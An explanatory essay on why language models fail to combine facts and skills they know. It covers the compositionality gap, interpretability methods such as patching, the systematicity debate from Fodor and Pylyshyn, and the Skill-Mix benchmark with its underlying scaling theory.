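# What failures to combine known skills and facts show about how language models compute

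## What are composition, reuse and the compositionality gap?

A language model may correctly answer that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that John Boyne was born in 1971. The same model may get the year wrong when asked for the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, if it can write only the year. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) includes this book in a large collection of two-step questions. When a small version of Meta's Llama 3 got every step right, it still got the combined answer wrong in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of question.

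This is odd by the standards of ordinary software. A program that can look up a book's author and a person's birth year needs nothing more to find the birth year of a book's author. Language models do need something more, which is a clue to how they work. They may build answers out of reusable parts, or they may learn many separate mappings that only look like reusable parts from the outside.

### One forward pass

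A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, in order. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron, processes each position by itself. After the last layer, a final step converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those scores. One such run, called a forward pass, yields one token. To get a second token, the system appends the first to the input and runs the model again, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues explain in *PatchLens* (2026).

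A transformer has the same number of layers however hard the question is. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), He, Fan and colleagues treat a forward pass as a circuit of constant depth. In a model with L layers, information can travel through at most L steps before the model must answer. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper. The only way to add depth is to produce a token and feed it back in. They trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a mathematical group, where each product depends on the one before. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length tested, while models that had to answer at once did well only on short sequences. The length at which their performance collapsed grew with the number of layers.

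A model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for two lookups in a row. The problem is probably that each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so later layers can't perform a lookup that only an earlier layer has learned. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a 40-layer model turns "John Boyne" into "1971" in layers 10 to 15, but doesn't work out who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* until layer 20. By then, the layers that could use the name have already run. If the model writes "John Boyne" in its answer, the name becomes input to the next forward pass and goes through layers 10 to 15, which can then look up the year.

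A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes it as generating intermediate tokens and conditioning on them before answering. The conditioning is the more important half, because it makes each written step input the model can use.

### Hops, bridge entities and primitives

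A composition is a task that can be solved by applying an operation f to the input x and then an operation g to the result, written g(f(x)). In the example, x is the book, f gives a book's author, and g gives a person's birth year. Each step is called a hop, and the intermediate answer f(x), here John Boyne, is called the bridge entity.

Neither operation has to recall a fact about the world. Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks include finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish (*bogus*, *authentic*, *auténtico*), and adding 100 to a number and doubling the sum (922, 1022, 2044). Defining a task in terms of f and g does not determine the steps used to compute it. In the arithmetic example, one can instead double 922 to get 1844, which becomes the bridge, and then add 200. For tasks with a second route like this, Khandelwal and Pavlick count the hops as solved only if the model can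 do the steps along both routes.

A primitive is an operation simple and general enough to be part of many tasks. "Person to birth year" is a good candidate, since questions about novelists, singers and film directors can all use it. "Book to birth year of its author" is a poor one. But this is a judgement about the task, and a model may divide the task differently. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's primitives may be whatever its training has left well represented, and that the model composes only to cover the rest. If so, a mapping that looks like two steps to a person could be a single step for the model.

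### Three hypotheses about a right answer

If the model answers 1971 to the combined question in one forward pass, it could have reached that answer in at least three ways.

The first is chaining with shared operations. In chaining, the model computes f(x) internally and then uses it as the input to g. The operations are shared if the machinery that takes John Boyne to 1971 in the chain also answers the plain question of when John Boyne was born. This is reuse in the full sense. If it occurs, correcting a wrong birth year in that machinery should change the answers to both questions.

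A model could also chain with duplicated operations. It would still compute "John Boyne" as an intermediate step, but the second lookup would use a separate copy of the knowledge, which later layers had learned for that step. A new fact taught as a plain question and answer might then never be added to that copy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, and its lower layers learned to produce the bridge entity. The model still got the combined answer wrong when training had presented the second fact only by itself, never as the second half of a composition. They then made the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four, and the model could answer these questions too.

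The remaining possibility is direct mapping, in which the model goes from x to g(f(x)) without computing f(x). Direct mapping overlaps with the idea of a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer without the composition. If a book's title and its author's birth year often appear close together in the training text, a model can learn to associate them without using the author. A direct mapping can also be more general than this. For example, a model might learn one transformation from landmarks to the capitals of their countries, which skips the country and still works for landmarks it has rarely seen. Some shortcuts hardly use x, such as guessing a famous capital whenever the question asks for a capital.

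These hypotheses concern how a model reaches a particular answer to a particular question. The same model may fit different hypotheses on different questions, and more than one process can contribute to the same answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

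All three routes end in the same output, so telling them apart usually requires looking inside the model. Two methods recur in this work. The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the model's final scoring step to the internal state at a middle layer. A researcher can then check whether "John Boyne" rises in the ranking before "1971" does. This gives only a partial view, because a word that ranks high at one layer may play no part in the answer, and information that the model uses may not appear as a word.

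Patching tests whether an internal state has a causal effect on a model's output. In the version that Heimersheim and Nanda describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the researcher saves an internal state from a run on one input, replaces the corresponding state in a run on another input with it, and sees how the output changes. For example, when Lincroft and colleagues put a state from a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris.

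### Counting the failures

The term "compositionality gap" comes from Press and colleagues (2022). Stated exactly, in the sense that later sections use, it is

gap = (questions with every hop right and the combined answer wrong) ÷ (questions with every hop right).

The denominator can cause confusion. In an invented example, a model is tested on 100 two-hop questions. It answers the first hop correctly in 75 cases, the second in 80, and both in 60.

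| | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hops right | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| At least one hop wrong | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The model gets 59 combined questions wrong. In 35 of them it lacks at least one of the two facts, which is enough to explain the failure. In the other 24, which are 24% of all questions, it knows both facts and still answers wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of such failures among the 60 questions for which the model knows both facts, so here it is 24/60, or 40%.

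The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. A second model might get both hops right on only 20 of the 100 questions and then fail 16 of those 20. Its failure rate over all 100 questions would be 16%, lower than the first model's 24%, but its compositionality gap would be 80% (16 of 20).

Published definitions differ. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap as a proportion of examples, which seems to mean the 24 in 100, but the percentages they plot are calculated like the 24 in 60. *Composition Collapse* (2026), by Yu, Xing and colleagues, describes the gap more loosely as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. In the table, that drop would be 36.5 points, from an average of 77.5% on the hops to 41%, and it mixes missing facts with failed combinations.

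*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) uses another measure for pairs of school mathematics problems, where the answer to the first problem supplies a number in the second. It multiplies the model's accuracies on the two sets of problems to get the expected accuracy on the pairs. For the invented model that is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, and the shortfall is 19 points. This measure is convenient when results haven't been matched question by question, but the expectation holds only if errors on the two parts are independent. It also counts as successes the five questions in the lower left of the table, which the model got right without having both hops. In a real dataset, such questions are worth checking because they are likely to include lucky guesses and shortcuts.

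Even with the right denominator, the measured gap depends on how we test whether a model "knows" a hop. One correct answer is weak evidence. A model that gives the right date once but misses it under a different wording will fail some combined questions because it doesn't know the fact reliably, and those failures will look like failures to compose. Yu and colleagues therefore admit a question only if the model answers each sub-question correctly on its own and gives each fact consistently across several paraphrases. The paraphrase check removed 15% to 44% of the cases that passed the sub-question check, and measured failure rates fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unreliable knowledge can therefore account for a fair part of a gap measured the usual way, though in their tests it was far from the whole gap.

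The formula also doesn't specify whether the model may write out the bridge entity. If it may not, one minus the gap is called latent composability. This is the share of cases where the model answers the combined question correctly without writing the intermediate step, out of those where it knows both facts. In the table, it is 36/60, or 60%, and the gap is 40%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the share of combined questions answered correctly when both sub-questions are, rather than the gap. A typical question in that paper asks for the birthday of somebody's friend. The friend is one of 100,000 individuals, so a model is very unlikely to guess the bridge entity.

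A model's accuracy over all questions is close to its latent composability only if it knows nearly all the facts involved. For example, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions without written steps. That percentage is based on all the questions, including any whose facts the model didn't know, but the dataset consists of facts that models can be expected to know.

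### Steps in a row and constraints at once

Everything so far concerns sequential composition, where the output of one step is the input to the next. People also speak of models "combining skills" in cases of joint satisfaction, where one piece of text has to meet several requirements together. For example, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the first and make sense after it. Neither requirement takes the other's result as its input, and there is no bridge entity to find.

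This difference affects what a failure means. If a model can rhyme and can write sensible lines but can't do both together, one explanation is that few lines do both, so finding one is harder than either task alone. That explanation doesn't apply to the birth-year question, which has exactly one answer and whose hops are no harder together than separately. The test conditions usually differ too. A model writing a poem produces many tokens and reads its own earlier words at every pass, whereas tests of latent composition are designed to prevent this.

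The two structures can be nested. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break before the second line, they found internal activity representing candidate final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Interfering with that activity changed how the line ended. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In those poems, the model met a joint requirement partly in sequence, by choosing a rhyme first and then writing a line that led up to it.

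## What can success or failure on a composed task show about how it is computed?

Without further assumptions, a test score can't show whether a model has reusable parts. The model could get a new combination right without them, or have them and still fail to combine two facts it knows.

### Two arguments, premise by premise

The argument from success runs as follows.

1. The model correctly answers combinations of f and g that are new to it.
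2. Only a model that carries out f and then g would get these answers right.
3. A model that carries out f and g in combination uses the same machinery as when it carries out each one alone.
4. So the model has reusable parts.

It is hard to establish whether a combination is new to a model trained on much of the web, and researchers can get this wrong even in a small, controlled experiment. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on miniature invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". They presented its success on new combinations as an answer to a long-standing challenge to neural networks. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues re-examined the 200 validation episodes, each with its own small language, in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). They found that, apart from the arbitrary choice of words and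 colours, 179 of the episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The model could have memorised these combinations and picked up the new labels from the examples in its input.

When a shortcut or a direct mapping also gives the right answers, a model can get them without computing f and then g. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In one task, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mixed one, which seems to require a grasp of "same" and "different". Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) recount in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that some animals solved it by responding to how varied a set of items was, without reasoning about relations.

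The remaining premise is that the model uses the same machinery in both settings. This is false if the model has separate copies of the same operations. Success would then show that the model has parts, but not that it reuses them.

The argument from failure looks tighter.

1. The model can carry out f, and it can carry out g.
2. It gets the combined question wrong.
3. A model with reusable operations for f and g would get it right.
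4. So the model has no reusable operations for f and g.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. But one correct answer doesn't prove that the model can carry out a hop reliably, which is why Yu and colleagues asked for each fact in several wordings. The test's format may also cause a wrong answer. The weakest premise is that a model with reusable operations would succeed. Such a model could still fail because the lookup it needs may be in layers that have already run by the time the bridge entity is available, or because another process may override a correct result.

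### The argument from systematicity

A well-known earlier version of the argument from success was about human minds. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that thought is the activity of a network of simple connected units. Transformers are broadly the same kind of network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn began by observing that mental abilities come in clusters. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and contrasted it with learning a language from a huge phrase book. Someone who learned that way could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

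If sentences have parts, the clusters are easy to explain. Someone who knows the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" and can put "John", "the girl" and "loves" into it can understand four sentences, including "the girl loves the girl". If every sentence were an unanalysed whole, there would be no reason why someone who understood one should understand the other three. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore preferred the theory that sentences have parts. They applied the same reasoning to thoughts and concluded that the thought that John loves the girl must have the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John. Because a connectionist network doesn't need to have such parts, they argued that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although the brain might use one to implement a system that does have parts.

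Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument offers reusable parts as the best explanation of a pattern found in all speakers. It was never meant to show that any system that behaves systematically must have such parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) make this point in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* with an imaginary language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list and use all four perfectly. The list would not explain why every mind that speaks the language has exactly these four sentences, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. But it may fully explain how one particular mind produces its sentences. Questions about a particular language model are usually about how that one system works, so perfect behaviour does not rule out a stored list.

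The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that having parts doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) retell his example in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*. A Turing machine, an idealised computer, has an alphabet that includes "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names reversed. The machine builds every sentence from parts that each contribute their meaning to the whole, yet it can't represent Mary loving John.

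Aizawa asked for a theory from which systematicity necessarily follows. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, reviews the book in which Aizawa compares the debate with the history of astronomy. Planets sometimes appear from the Earth to move backwards. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add extra circles to account for this, whereas it follows directly if the Earth and the planets all go round the Sun. Aizawa concluded that neither connectionism nor the theory of symbols with parts explains systematicity by this standard, because each needs an added assumption to rule out its unsystematic versions. Phillips suggests that the standard may be at fault rather than the theories, since what suits astronomy may not suit the study of the mind.

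Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a machine like Aizawa's would have to be contrived. Somebody must add a rule about which names may go in which position, and a system without that rule is simpler. Systems of symbols are therefore systematic by default, though not by necessity. That seems a reasonable reply about human minds, but it helps less with transformers, because the fixed order of their layers can impose such a restriction without anybody writing a rule.

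Eponon and colleagues argue that current models' failures on chained problems are what we should expect from an architecture that allows systematic combination without requiring it. But models with such an architecture could also succeed, so the failures only weakly support this diagnosis unless the researchers can say how often models should fail, and on which questions.

### Competence and performance

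The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the distinction to explain why people struggle with the grammatical sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". People have no trouble with the repeated embedding in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", so embedding alone can't explain the difficulty. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed it to a general competence working with limited resources.

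*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists three things that can limit a language model's performance, drawn from earlier work by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf: extra demands made by the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms. For example, a model may fail to count the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens and has no direct access to the letters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with false-belief tests, which ask what someone with mistaken information will think or do. A model trained only to continue text may fail to answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings show the relevant ability.

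*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that if we excuse people's grammatical slips as errors of performance, it may be inconsistent to count every slip by a model against its competence, especially when competing circuits cause the slip.

A defender of reuse could use this distinction to explain away any failure on two-hop questions by blaming some unnamed interference. To be useful, the explanation has to name an obstacle that a researcher can remove, and removing it should improve the model's accuracy. One such test is to let the model write down the bridge entity. If accuracy recovers, the model had both facts in a usable form, and the obstacle was something about doing both steps in one forward pass. Whether we then say that the model "had the competence" depends partly on how we define competence, so it is more informative to say which operation is available and at which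 point in the computation.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing a single accuracy figure with a profile of where a model fails when the logical form of a problem stays fixed but its wording, size and distracting material vary. In these tests, writing out the reasoning helped models do well on a wider range of problems, and additional training improved their results on held-out problems, but substantial failures remained. A higher score could mean that a model succeeds on a wider range of problems without having the general ability.

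The opposite mistake is to assume that a model which solves a problem differently from a person can't have a general solution. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call this mechanistic chauvinism in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. A model with its own general algorithm for addition can add. Likewise, a direct mapping from landmarks to capitals may be general enough to count as competence. Finding such a mapping would show that the model doesn't get its answers by chaining two lookups, but it wouldn't settle whether the model has the ability.

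### What a result means depends on the test

Many researchers define composition by behaviour alone. In a 2024 survey, McCurdy and colleagues asked people in the field to rate a definition of "compositional behaviour" as a model's tendency to get an input right when it gets the parts right, with a person deciding what the parts are. Respondents broadly accepted the definition and agreed that the models of the time did not yet meet it. For two-hop questions, this tendency is one minus the compositionality gap, so a behavioural test can establish compositional behaviour in this sense. But, as Vegner and colleagues object, the definition leaves out what the model saw in training, and without that we can't tell whether the model is recombining parts or repeating combinations from training.

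Vegner and colleagues separate systematic behaviour from systematic representations, which are internal states built from reusable parts, and discuss three cases.

The first is a test that doesn't require the ability, so neither success nor failure on it is much evidence about the model's representations. In SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that Lake and Baroni published in 2018, a model must turn phrases such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the designers withheld up to 99% of the commands from training at random. Even with 98% withheld, the test commands without an "and" had each appeared inside longer training commands about eight times on average. In a harder version, the model has seen a word such as "run" only by itself and must handle "run twice and jump". Other researchers argued that simple modelling tricks were enough for good results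 even on this version.

Failure can mislead in the same way. In the COGS benchmark, models translate sentences into logical formulas. A revised version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that preserved their meaning. The same models then did much better on new sentence structures, so the notation had caused part of what looked like an inability to handle structure.

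Judging whether a test is valid requires knowing exactly what is new in it. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity means handling familiar words in new combinations, but only in positions where the system has already seen those words, while strong systematicity extends to positions where it has never seen them. For two-hop questions, the matching distinction is whether a model has seen a fact as the second half of other compositions or only by itself. The transformer of Zhang and colleagues failed when it had seen the fact only by itself.

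Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers would say that a model that succeeds on a valid test must have systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues think that proving this still requires looking inside the model, and note that a model that succeeded without such representations would be a theoretical breakthrough, since it would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Inferring an ability from success on a valid test is somewhat circular. If "valid" means that only the ability in question can produce success, then success proves the ability by definition, and the difficulty lies in showing that the test is valid.

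Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, tested models on new combinations of familiar structures and also examined their internal workings. They trained small versions of T5, a Google language model, to turn sentences into logical formulas. The training data included passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses, but never both in one sentence. The main model got every held-out sentence right, including those that combined the two structures. Cao and Wang then found an internal signal for who did what to whom, and showed that interfering with it changed the output more than comparable interference elsewhere did.

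The third case, failure on a valid test, has two possible explanations. The model may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them because a less systematic component comes between them and the output. Vegner and colleagues cite an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) that supports the second explanation, at least in part. A transformer learned a task with hidden variables, and the researchers could read those variables from its internal states, but it still failed on new kinds of combination. When they added a second network that took the variables as explicit input, the system succeeded.

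### A gap without any failure of reuse

We have to allow for ordinary unreliability even when a test of composition is perfect. Suppose a model always chains the hops, always reuses the same operations, and gets each hop right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. It gets both hops of a two-hop question right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The figure is still 81% if we select only the questions for which it got both hops right when asked separately, because those earlier successes don't make it more reliable on the next attempt. The compositionality gap, the share of these selected questions it gets wrong, is therefore 19%, even though the model never fails to reuse its operations. With three hops, the gap would be about 27%.

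This depends on the kind of error behind the 90% figure. If the model always recalls 90% of the facts correctly and never gets the other 10% right, then selecting the questions with both hops right removes all the errors, and a model that chains the hops would have no gap.

Real models are probably in between. Suppose a model always answers correctly on half the facts and does so 80% of the time on the other half, so the average is again 90%. If we require one correct answer for each hop, the expected gap is 17%. If we require correct answers to five wordings of each hop, treating these as independent attempts, the gap falls to just under 10%. Stricter screening shrinks this part of the gap but doesn't eliminate it. A fairer baseline is the product of the two hops' reliabilities, each estimated from repeated questions in different wordings. Only the shortfall below that product should count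 as evidence of trouble with composition.

### How far should one gap score shift our beliefs?

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on the weakness of a single score. To update belief in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E, multiply the probability of H by the probability of E if H is true, then divide by the total for all the hypotheses:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ Σ P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ)

We give each of the three hypotheses about how a model reaches its right answers a starting probability of one third, and assume that one process handles all questions of the kind tested. We then find that the model has a compositionality gap between 30% and 50%. Shared operations could produce this result through unreliable hops or an unhelpful order of layers, duplicated operations through omissions in the second copy, and direct mapping through pairs that the model never learned to associate. None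 of the hypotheses predicts how large the gap should be, so the probability of this result should be similar under all three. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

The table also includes a control for questions the model answers correctly. A researcher changes a birth year in the components that answer the plain question and checks whether the combined answer changes with it.

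| | Shared operations | Duplicated operations | Direct mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Assumed chance of a 30–50% gap | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Belief after seeing the gap | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| Assumed chance that the combined answer changes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Belief if it changes | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| Belief if it does not change | 4% | 50% | 46% |

The gap score hardly changes the probabilities, but the control moves the probability of shared operations from 28% to either 82% or 4%, depending on the result. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the likelihoods, which is at most 1.4 to 1 for the gap and at most 18 to 1 for a changed answer.

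If the combined answer doesn't change, duplicated operations and direct mapping remain about equally likely, and the researcher needs a different control to separate them. The researcher could replace the internal state for John Boyne with the state for another author and check whether the answer becomes that author's birth year. If this outcome has a probability of 0.80 under either form of chaining and 0.05 under direct mapping, observing it raises belief in duplicated operations from 50% to 88%.

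The experiment provides much weaker evidence if it is poorly controlled. If changing the stored birth year also tends to affect other parts of the model, the combined answer might change with probability 0.60, 0.40 or 0.30 under the three hypotheses. Seeing the answer change would then raise belief in shared operations only from 28% to 39%.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

The table below shows what we would expect under each hypothesis on questions like the birth-year example. The first three observations are behavioural, and the others require access to the model's internal states.

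| Observation | Shared operations | Duplicated operations | Direct mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model combines two facts that never appeared together in training | Expected | Expected if the second copy holds the fact | Unlikely, unless the mapping is general |
| It learns a new birth year from plain questions and uses it in combined ones | Expected, if the lookup is within reach | Unlikely | Unlikely |
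| A wrong birth year in its plain answer comes back in its combined answer | Expected | Only if both copies have the error | Only if the training text repeats the error |
| A researcher can read the bridge entity from its internal states | Expected | Expected | Not needed, but possible as a by-product |
| Swapping in another author's state gives that author's birth year | Expected | Expected | Unlikely |
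| Changing the year in the machinery for the plain question changes the combined answer | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The table leaves out recovery after the model writes the bridge entity, because all three hypotheses allow it. A model that relies on direct mappings in a single forward pass can still look up the author, write the name and then look up the year. Recovery shows only that missing facts didn't cause the failure.

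Internal observations can also mislead, especially on their own. Cao and Wang tested their procedure on 41 cases in which they already knew whether the model used a given signal. The model used it in 7 of them. Among the other 34, treating every readable signal as used gave 13 false positives, and relying on interventions without checking their side effects gave 7. The full procedure required a signal to be readable, to affect the output more than controls did, and to pass the side-effect checks. It gave 1 false positive and missed none of the 7 signals the model used, though it withheld judgement on 6 of the 41 cases.

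The observations should also come from the same questions. A model may chain facts when the author is obscure but rely on a direct mapping when the book is famous. If one experiment detects the bridge entity on the first kind of question and another measures high accuracy on the second, the results don't show that the bridge entity produced the accurate answers.

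## Can models combine language skills in ways they have not seen?

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can combine randomly chosen language skills in a short text. One version might ask for a metaphor, a logical argument and a deliberate irrelevance in two sentences about sewing. A two-hop question has one right answer, which a model may have met in training, but a writing task like this can have billions of versions, and probably nobody has ever written a passage that fits this one. The test measures joint satisfaction rather than chaining, since no skill takes another's result as its input. Its main attraction is that it allows a rough count of how many combinations a model could have seen before.

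### How Skill-Mix works

The test draws on 101 skills and 100 topics. Each skill has an entry or listing on Wikipedia, so it should have appeared in every large model's training data. Examples are metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question), modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and folk physics (such as knowing that a pen will fall if it rolls off a table). Yu and colleagues left out skills that combine badly with others and skills that appear in almost any English text, because a model could show the latter by accident. The topics, such as duelling and beekeeping, are uncommon in ordinary text but not obscure.

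For each question, a program picks k skills and one topic at random. At k=5 there are about 79 million sets of skills, which combine with the topics to give 7.9 billion possible questions. The prompt gives a definition and an example of each skill and asks for a short passage on the topic that illustrates all the skills. A follow-up prompt asks the model to improve its answer and keep it to k−1 sentences, so the model can't simply give each skill its own sentence.

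Another model, usually GPT-4, then grades the passage out of k+3 points, with one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The grader marks every passage three times, and the majority decides each point. The model being tested gets three attempts at each question, and only the best one counts, which raises the scores a good deal. If all questions at a given k were equally hard, a reported success rate of 36% would mean about 14% per attempt.

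In one example from the paper, the prompt asks for at most two sentences about sewing that illustrate modus ponens, a red herring and a metaphor. The answer, modelled on real GPT-4 output, begins with the claim that if needles were the keys to crafting melodies, every perfect stitch would be a note in a symphony. It ends with a question about whether anyone has noticed that the early bird sounds like Mozart. The grades were as follows.

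| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 0 |
| Red herring | 1 |
| Metaphor | 1 |
| On the topic of sewing | 0.5 |
| Makes sense | 1 |
| At most two sentences | 1 |
| Total | 4.5 out of 6 |

The answer contains an "if P then Q" statement but never asserts P or concludes Q, so it doesn't use modus ponens. The most common measure, the rate of full marks, counts it as a failure.

The test isn't easy for people either. When Yu and colleagues tried it themselves at k=4, they took more than seven minutes per question on average.

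### Scores from 2023

The table shows the share of questions on which GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, earned full marks. GPT-4 graded both models' answers. Yu and colleagues stopped testing a model once its score fell below 5%.

| Model and grading | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 | k=5 | k=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, no credit for named skills | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
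| GPT-4, the same, without common skills | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, standard | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, no credit for named skills | 25% | 1% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the same, without common skills | 22% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The stricter versions address two ways a model can score too easily. Models sometimes name a skill instead of showing it, for example by writing that a speaker's self-serving bias was evident. Withdrawing credit for this lowered GPT-4's score by a few points at k=2 and by a third at k=5 and k=6. Yu and colleagues also found 17 skills that occurred in at least 5% of sampled web text. Excluding these skills made no clear difference to GPT-4's score up to k=4, but halved it at k=5 and more than halved it at k=6.

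These figures are old, and comparable ones for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Later work has mainly used Skill-Mix to test training methods on small models. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, asked models to combine one literary and one rhetorical skill. With a few examples in the prompt and no extra training, Llama 2-7B got full marks on 4.1% of questions and Qwen 2.5-7B on 34.7%. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, tried to train skills separately and then combine them, and used GPT-5 to grade a three-billion-parameter Llama model on two skills it had handled badly. Both tests covered a narrower range of skills than the original Skill-Mix, so their results can't be compared directly with those from 2023.

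### Why scaling might improve combinations

Skill-Mix grew out of a mathematical argument that larger models should get better at combinations almost as a matter of course. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data. For one family of models with N parameters and D training tokens, the law is

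loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant 1.61 represents the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The rest is excess loss, which roughly halves when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal connect this excess to misunderstanding. For example, in a sentence where councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, a reader knows that "they" are the councilmen. A model that cannot tell which group "they" refers to will predict the surrounding text badly, which adds to its excess loss.

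The argument depends on strong assumptions. One is that every passage requires k skills, drawn at random from a long list that nobody has to write down. Another is that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and that its errors on them closely track its excess loss. A model's competence at a skill is then its success rate on passages that need the skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on passages that need both.

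Suppose that a model makes mistakes on a share θ of all passages. We don't know which ones, and they could all involve the same few skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to limit how bad this can get. Because each passage mixes skills at random, a small set of passages can't contain most of the appearances of many different skills. At least a share 1−α of the skills must have an error rate of at most βθ whenever

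H(θ) < k × θ × D(αβ ‖ α),

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1−θ) log(1−θ) and D(x ‖ α) = x log(x/α) + (1−x) log((1−x)/(1−α)). Roughly, the left side counts the ways of choosing the passages with mistakes, and the right side measures how unlikely any one choice is to pile its mistakes on the same skills. If the right side is larger, we should expect no such choice to exist.

If each passage uses eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, the formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 31%. After a tenfold increase in scale, the model makes mistakes on 5% of passages, and that limit drops to about 16%.

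Arora and Goyal extend the argument from single skills to pairs by joining the passages two at a time. The larger model errs on 5% of single passages, so it errs somewhere in at most 10% of the joined ones. Each joined passage uses 16 random skills, or eight random pairs. These numbers match those for the small model on single skills, so at least 80% of pairs have an error rate of at most 31%. Another tenfold increase in scale gives the same guarantee for sets of four, and another for sets of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 2.5×10^27 sets of eight, far more than any training corpus could contain.

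This is a neat result, but I find the gluing step less informative about composition than it looks. The glued passages come with no new questions, so a pair can consist of one skill from each half without any test of whether the model can use one skill on the other half's material. Arora and Goyal say they have no definition of what it means to combine skills, and present this as an advantage because the proof doesn't depend on one. They also note that the guarantees hold only for text like the training text, that models may never learn some skills and combinations, and that the theory doesn't yet cover writing, which Skill-Mix tests.

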